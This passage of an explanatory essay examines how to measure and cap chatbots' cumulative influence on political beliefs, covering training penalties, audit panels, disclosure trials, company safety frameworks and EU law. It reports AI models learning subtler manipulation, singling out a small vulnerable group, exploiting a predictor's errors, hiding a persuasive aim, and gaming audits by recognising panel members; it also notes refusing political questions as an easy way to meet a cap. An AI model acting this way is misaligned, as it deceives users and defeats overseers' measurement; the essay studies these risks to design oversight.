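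The researchers also trained recommenders on the learned model of users, which is closer to what a company could do in practice. The penalised version's combined score on the true simulated users was 15.52, almost as high as the earlier 16.05. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised version's score, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the two versions correctly. In this experiment, then, the predictor was least accurate for the system that changed users most, which is where accuracy matters most for a penalty.

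Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain from changing preferences. A recommender may gain less from changing real users' preferences, which also depend on beliefs about the world that the simulation left out.

### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the system change people but stop it from gaining reward by doing so. Their method is meant for "delicate states", which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They give political beliefs as a possible example.

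In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, a system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 unit of reward. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the system does. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the system takes the long path.

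For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to score each reply by the rating the user would have given if their beliefs had not changed. Suppose 0.2 of the persuasive reply's reward came from changing the user's beliefs. Its score would drop from 1.0 to 0.8, and the balanced reply would score higher even without a penalty on influence. The developer would still have to estimate the rating under unchanged beliefs, because no experiment on that user can reveal it.

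Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in preferences and left the recommendations about as accurate. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method is safe only if unintended effects are mostly harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because people are influenced from many directions, but that is less reassuring if many people rely on a few chatbots with similar slants. A model could also keep a slant from its training data under this method, because the slant didn't arise from any reward for persuading people.

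### Penalties with an allowance

A penalty can also leave small changes alone and apply only above a threshold. *Co-Alignment* (2025) uses such a penalty on how far a person's behaviour moves from where it started:

penalty = *L* × max(0, distance − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.1 points, the balanced reply in the first example incurs no penalty, so it scores higher than the empty reply for every value of *L*. It scores higher than the persuasive reply whenever *L* is above 0.2. The developer therefore no longer risks setting *L* too high in this example. However, the training process in *Co-Alignment* adjusts the human's behaviour with the same algorithm as the AI's, which is possible only if the human is simulated.

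*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a side-effect penalty to language models that do favours for one another. Some favours were traps that could damage the work of an absent team. The penalty cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Part of the improvement therefore came from helping less, a milder form of avoiding influence by giving an empty reply. Automatic feedback about which code had caused an error helped the models find safer ways to grant favours. Software tests can provide this feedback because broken code produces visible errors, but a chatbot usually gets no signal when a user's opinion shifts.

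### Why this doesn't yet cap the total

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply outside simple environments because they require the designer to observe the state. In a grid game, the program stores the position of every object. A chatbot's only evidence of a user's beliefs is what the user types, and developers can't survey a person after each of the many replies a model writes in training, so they need another model to predict the change in belief.

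*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested how well language models can predict how much a conversation changes a person's belief. Its 1,035 participants in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in most conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each conversation, along with the first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones, so the predictions carry some information. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, and guessing the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22.

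Averaging over many users would cancel the random part of these errors, but not a consistent bias. GPT-4o's predictions were too low by 1.27 points on average, and Llama's were too high by 2.80. These biases are about 10 and 22 times the limit of 0.125 points in the earlier budget example. Comparing predictions for two versions of a chatbot would remove any bias they share, but the bias may differ between a subtle reply and an openly persuasive one. Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse. Of the nine scores tested, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how much people's beliefs changed, with a correlation of 0.14.

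Training can also teach the model to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a fourth reply about the tax earns 1.0 and actually moves the user by 0.6 points, but the predictor scores the shift as only 0.1. This reply beats the balanced one for every value of *L*, so raising the penalty doesn't help. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. The filtering reduced harmful behaviour in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

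A penalty on single conversations wouldn't cap a model's total influence on a population, even if the predictor were perfect. With *L* at 1, the balanced reply scores highest and moves each user by 0.1 points. If all 10 million adults in the invented country ask once, the total is 1 million person-points, or 80% of the budget of 1.25 million. If each adult asked again, the total could exceed the budget, but the penalty for each reply would stay the same.

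Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A developer could follow this principle by raising *L* as a chatbot gains users. In the three-reply example, though, the model would switch to the empty reply once *L* passed 7.

### Penalising the average slant of many answers

A partial remedy is to penalise the slant of a large batch of answers. The developer has simulated users ask about the tax in 10,000 different ways. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer +1 if it favours the tax, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it does neither. Training then maximises:

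average reward − *L* × (average slant)²

Suppose 4,000 answers favour the tax, 3,000 oppose it and 3,000 do neither. The average slant is +0.1. Chance variation in a batch of this size is about 0.008, so the slant is easy to detect. With 100 answers, chance variation would be about 0.08, and the developer could barely tell the slant from zero.

With *L* at 1, the penalty effectively takes 0.2 from the reward of each answer that favours the tax and adds 0.2 to each one that opposes it. These adjustments shrink as the average approaches zero. The judge scores only the text, so the developer doesn't need to predict anyone's beliefs.

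However, this penalty has the same loophole as a cap on net change. If one-sided replies earn 1.0 and balanced ones earn 0.9, the model scores highest by persuading half the users to support the tax and the other half to oppose it. The developer therefore also needs to penalize one-sidedness in each answer.

Like the budget, the batch penalty should apply separately to each group of users. In the earlier exposure table, the model could bring the average slant on the tax to zero by changing only its answers to opponents, from −0.1 to −0.35. Its answers to supporters would stay at +0.3, so the gap between the two groups would widen from 0.4 to 0.65.

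This doesn't work for groups that are too small or that the developer doesn't know about. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved normally with almost everyone else. If a chatbot gave 2% of users completely one-sided answers and everyone else balanced ones, its average slant would be only 0.02 out of a maximum of 1.

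The batch also has to resemble real use. Simulated users have the biases of the model that generates them, so questions from real users would be a better starting point, with more weight on the common ones. The batch must also leave out questions with well-established answers, or the penalty would teach the model to argue against facts half the time.

A slant of zero also means only that the judge found none. If the judge rates answers that slightly favour the tax as neutral, the model will learn to write such answers. Scoring the finished model with different judges, on questions held out of training, would reveal some of these errors. It wouldn't reveal a slant that all the judges share, or show how much the remaining slant changes real people's beliefs.

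## Enforcing a limit on a system in use

A model trained to keep its influence small can still exceed its budget once millions of people use it. Someone therefore has to keep measuring its influence after release, and to know in advance what will happen if it exceeds the budget.

A basic procedure needs a tracking panel, an alarm level and an agreed response. An outside body, such as a university or a national statistics office, recruits several thousand users and a holdout group of the same size, then surveys both every three months on a list of issues. The alarm goes off if the groups' average views on an issue differ by more than a set amount in either direction. The response could then be:

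1. The outside body surveys a fresh sample on that issue, and testers score the chatbot's current answers for slant.
2. If the second survey confirms the difference, the company has a month to find the cause and correct it.
3. If the difference remains after that, the company goes back to an earlier version of the model, and the regulator publishes the results.

Testers can also score slant daily between surveys, since that takes only software. If slant changes sharply after an update, the outside body can survey people early.

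### How often the alarm is wrong

Suppose the panel has 5,000 users and 5,000 holdouts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between them, is √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000), or 0.02 SD. With the alarm level at 0.05 SD, the chance of an alarm depends on the true effect:

| True effect | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.03 SD | 16% |
| 0.05 SD | 50% |
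| 0.07 SD | 84% |
| 0.09 SD | 98% |

A true effect of 0.03 SD is below the alarm level but triggers the alarm 16% of the time, and the panel misses a true effect of 0.07 SD just as often. These rates may be tolerable for one issue, but if the panel covers 40 issues and the true effect on each is 0.03 SD, the auditor should expect about six false alarms per survey, or about 25 a year.

The repeat survey removes most of these false alarms. Both surveys would exceed the alarm level by chance only 2.5% of the time, so about one of the 40 issues would reach the company. However, the panel would then catch an effect of 0.07 SD only 71% of the time.

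More precise measurement reduces both kinds of error. If the outside body also surveys everyone before the holdout period starts, and those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, the standard error falls to 0.012 SD. With a single survey, each error then occurs about 5% of the time, which means about two false alarms over 40 issues.

The alarm level also has to match the budget. On a 0-to-100 scale with an SD of 25, 0.05 SD is 1.25 points. Across the 2 million users in the invented country, that is 2.5 million person-points, twice the budget in the earlier example. To enforce that budget, the alarm would have to go off at 0.025 SD. Halving the standard error to match would take four times as many people, or 20,000 in each group.

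### Correcting the answers

The most direct response to a confirmed alarm is to change the answers that caused it. The evidence that this works is indirect. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved readers slightly in a liberal direction, and telling it to use a conservative framing moved them about as far the other way. So an instruction can be strong enough to remove a slant, but it can also replace it with an opposite slant of about the same size. A company should test a correction on readers before releasing it, then score the other issues again in case the correction affected them too.

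A company can also have the chatbot give balanced answers that present several views, like those Stray and colleagues tested, but these may still move people's beliefs. The panel could test this by giving a random half of its users balanced answers on the issue that set off the alarm.

### Telling people about the AI and its aims

If the slant is hard to remove, a notice might make people more resistant to it. The EU already requires one kind of notice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has obliged chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

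A week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice reduces persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot followed the most effective prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. Participants saw one of three screens:

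| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0-to-100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, and the test was precise enough to exclude an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, since 98% to 99% of every group said afterwards that they had. Disclosing the aim cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval from 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw this disclosure argued back more and considered the campaign's methods less acceptable.

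The third screen combined several pieces of information, including the instruction to conceal the aim, so it isn't possible to tell from the trial which of them mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade, and they expect that a notice may lose its effect as people get used to it. A notice also works only if the chatbot's operator reports the aim honestly, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

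An unintended slant is harder to disclose because there is no aim to report. A company could instead show the latest audit result, for example that the chatbot's answers slightly favour the tax. This trial didn't test that kind of notice.

A general warning doesn't require anyone to know or admit what a chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) tested a one-paragraph lesson in AI literacy in two experiments involving 3,208 Americans. The lesson said that language models can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively.

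In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its effect by 1.8 points. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, though this estimate was less certain (p = 0.053). A more specific warning, which also revealed which side the model would take, did not work detectably better. Combining the results as percentages, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

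The 48% figure depends on how the results are combined. The average reduction was 2.1 scale points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points. Dividing the first by the second suggests that a typical reduction could be closer to a quarter than a half, but this is only a rough check because the two averages weight the experiments differently.

If a warning did halve the effect of a chatbot that moves 2 million users by 1.25 points each, the total would fall from 2.5 million person-points to 1.25 million, exactly the budget. But in both trials, researchers told the model to persuade. Neither trial shows how a warning would change the effect of ordinary answers, or whether it would also make people resist accurate corrections.

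### Restricting persuasive uses

Companies can also forbid customers to use a chatbot for political persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and pointed instead to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, prohibits political advertising and rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

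The benefit of banning persuasive uses depends on how much of the total effect they cause. In the earlier example, campaign chatbots held 1% of conversations but caused about half of the average effect of 0.19 points. If a company blocked three quarters of those conversations, the average would fall to about 0.12 points. Most of the remaining effect would come from ordinary answers, which the ban doesn't cover.

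### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that describe which risks they test for before releasing a model. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded it from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and leaves persuasion out. By then, OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

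OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this reasoning and rejects it. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers disagreed about the change. One called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another considered it reasonable to rely on terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. A chatbot's total influence is hard to evaluate before release because it depends on who uses it and what they ask. That is a reason to measure it after release, which OpenAI's terms of service don't do.

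OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The document includes "harmful manipulation", defined as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. It sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Monitoring of this kind looks for people who misuse the model, so it could miss a slant in ordinary answers. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as well, but for reasons that concerned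 hacking.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more specific. It defines a critical level of manipulative capability, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe extra harm could reasonably result. The baseline for that extra harm is a world without generative AI. But the framework gives no figure for "substantially", and Google describes this level, too, as exploratory.

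In Google's tests for manipulation, researchers randomly assign participants to a non-AI baseline or to a model with explicit or non-explicit steering, then measure attitudes and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is close to the standard experiment on one conversation. Google could estimate total influence by multiplying such results by exposure, but the framework doesn't require this.

It also lets Google take other companies' models into account. If competing models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google may judge that its own model adds little risk. If three companies' chatbots shared a slant, each company could use this reasoning to conclude that its own chatbot was acceptable.

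The thresholds Anthropic lists for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not persuasion. The company instead assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's summary of that framework describes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do, but mentions no limit on their total influence.

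### What EU law requires

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that describes the tax accurately but a little too favourably is almost certainly not covered, however many people it influences.

The Act's rules for the most capable models cover a wider range of risks. The *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to comply with them, though following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, and describes that risk as including the targeting of large populations. But each company defines its own risk levels, and OpenAI and Google have so far produced the exploratory entries described above. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models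 released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to dealing with cumulative influence. It requires the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

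*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that come with designation: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and public reporting. Together these could support a tracking panel. An auditor could ask how OpenAI knows that ChatGPT's answers don't shift opinion before an election, and researchers could request data to check the reply. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. If the Commission interprets "search function" narrowly, the duties wouldn't cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web, which can also be slanted.

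Neither EU law sets a maximum for how far a system may move a population's beliefs, and OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't either. Under the Digital Services Act, a service can enter the strictest tier once it has 45 million monthly EU users, but that threshold measures audience size, as older limits on media power tend to do.

### Older caps on influence

Under Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, regulators presume a company has dominant power over public opinion if its channels account for 30% of television viewing over a year. The company then can't acquire more channels, and may have to sell some or give airtime to independent producers. The threshold can fall to 25% if the company is also strong in related media. In the US, a 2004 law bars one company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of households. Campaign spending limits are set in money,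 and Prat's index of media power, described earlier, uses shares of voters' attention.

| Limit or index | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| German audience-share rule | Share of television viewing | Whether the channels are slanted |
| US television cap | Households that stations can reach | Whether anyone watches |
| Campaign spending limits | Money spent | How many people the spending persuades |
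| Prat's index | Share of voters' attention | Whether the source is slanted |
| Influence budget | Change in belief compared with a baseline | Whether the change is for the better |

None of the first four measures belief, mainly because what they do measure is much easier to establish. Audience ratings and invoices already exist, and two auditors who examine them should get the same answer. Regulators can also act on them before any harm occurs and without judging what anyone said. Measuring belief change was hardly an option for television, since a broadcaster couldn't send different news to a random half of its viewers. A chatbot company can give different versions of its model to randomly chosen users, so this reason for relying on audience size is weaker for chatbots.

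Substitutes can also go out of date. The US cap counts only half the households that a UHF station reaches, because UHF signals were once weaker. Regulators still applied the discount years after digital broadcasting removed the weakness. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households and still comply.

An audience-share rule for chatbots would be easy to apply, but it would miss a slant that several companies share. If four chatbots each had a quarter of all political conversations, none would reach a 30% limit, even if all four pushed opinion in the same direction. The effect of a 30% limit also depends on whether it applies to viewing or to attention. If television is half of what people use to follow the news, 30% of viewing is only 15% of attention. By Prat's formula, a source with 15% of attention could overturn a winning margin of about 18 points if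 all its viewers believed it, compared with 43 points for a source with 30%.

### Lin's proposal for campaign chatbots

Lin would count campaign chatbots under Canada's spending limits and bring more of them under its rules on political advertising. Paying another website to host a chatbot, a platform to promote it, or an intermediary for each conversation would count as placing an advertisement. The chatbot would then need a statement of who authorised it, and large platforms would have to list it in their public registries of political advertisements.

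Lin also asks Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, to confirm that a campaign must report a chatbot's full cost even if it built the chatbot before the campaign began. Otherwise a party could build the chatbot early and use it later without most of the cost counting towards its spending limit. Running costs would count for the part of the year that falls within the election period.

Because each conversation is different, a registry can't show what a chatbot told voters. Lin therefore suggests that sponsors keep a written record, available to officials on request, of what the chatbot may promote or oppose and which claims it must not make. An auditor could use this record to choose questions for a slant test, then compare the chatbot's answers with the sponsor's instructions.

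The proposal also includes a notice, shown both during and outside election periods, that identifies the chatbot as an AI and names its sponsor. The UK trial suggests that this may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people who also saw the AI label still moved by 13 points. A notice that stated the aim and quoted the chatbot's instructions did reduce the effect. Canada could require the notice to include a summary of the record that Lin wants sponsors to keep.

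### Free expression and the power to set limits

A limit on influence could discourage companies from letting chatbots make lawful and accurate arguments that people want to hear. It would probably face a constitutional challenge in the US. The Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because they restricted speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how far these rulings protect a chatbot's answers.

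A good reply to the charge of censorship is that a cap on cumulative influence doesn't prohibit any particular argument. It applies to the average effect of a great many answers, so a user who asks for the best case for a tax can still get it. But the company still has an incentive to be cautious, and refusing political questions may be the easiest way to stay under the cap, so the regulator should publish refusal rates next to the measured influence. Where a legal cap isn't possible, companies could adopt one voluntarily, and researchers could still measure and publish the total influence.

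Whoever sets the limit also gains power over public debate. Suppose a chatbot accurately explains a corruption scandal and support for the government falls by 2 points. If the government controlled the list of issues the limit covers, it could add its own approval rating and call the fall excessive influence. Exempting factual matters helps only if the government doesn't also decide what counts as a fact.

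Dividing the work reduces this risk. Parties from both sides could agree on the issues, a university could run the panel, and any order to withdraw a model could require a court's approval. The same limit should apply in both directions, and the outside body should publish its data. A company also needs a way to challenge the judgements involved in converting a chatbot's influence into a single number. Germany's commission on media concentration made similar judgements in 2006, when it converted the influence of the publisher Axel Springer's newspapers into an equivalent share of television viewing and blocked Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. Courts later ruled the decision unlawful.

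### Gaming the measurement

A company could meet the limit on the panel while breaking it elsewhere. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A chatbot that recognised panel members could likewise give them more balanced answers. Panel members should therefore use ordinary accounts, and their names should be kept from the company. Keeping the names secret is difficult when the company runs the holdout, but it could assign versions to a much larger group of users without knowing which of them the outside body will survey. The auditor can also compare the answers panel members receive with those in chat histories that other users donate, though this raises the privacy problems discussed earlier.

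Hiding the list of issues also matters, because a company that knows which 40 issues the panel tracks can correct those and ignore the rest. The outside body could instead draw 40 issues at random each quarter from a list of 200. If the chatbot is slanted on ten of the 200, the draw has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, so the company has to keep the chatbot's slant low on the whole list. The panel could then no longer follow every issue continuously, so it might keep 20 permanent issues and draw the other 20.

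### Open models and users who switch

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. The developer then can't withdraw the model or create a holdout group for it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even a small open model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so restricting only the best-known chatbots wouldn't prevent all AI persuasion.

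But a model on a laptop has no audience until someone attracts one. If a popular service is built on an open model, the limit can apply to the service's operator. A campaign that uses an open model is subject to election law, and Lin's proposal covers chatbots that campaigns build on other companies' models. That leaves covert groups, which won't register or disclose anything. General warnings may help against these groups because they don't depend on the persuader's cooperation.

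Users can also leave a chatbot that has to comply. Suppose a company has 1.5 million users and moves each of them by 0.5 points, or 750,000 person-points in total. It then makes its answers more balanced, which cuts the effect to 0.2 points. If 20% of its users dislike the change and move to a small competitor that shifts them by 2 points each, the total becomes:

1.2 million × 0.2 + 0.3 million × 2 = 840,000 person-points

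The company has reduced its own influence by more than two thirds, but the total has risen. In this example, the total rises whenever more than one user in six leaves.

The best available evidence on whether people would leave is Stray and colleagues' approval ratings. Balanced answers lowered approval only slightly on average, but much more among conservatives when the topic was abortion. The people who leave might therefore be mostly those with strong views, who could then end up with a chatbot that agrees with them. A regulator can reduce this problem by applying the same per-user limit to every service above a fairly small size. It should also survey a random sample of the whole population, so that the measurement still includes people who switch services.
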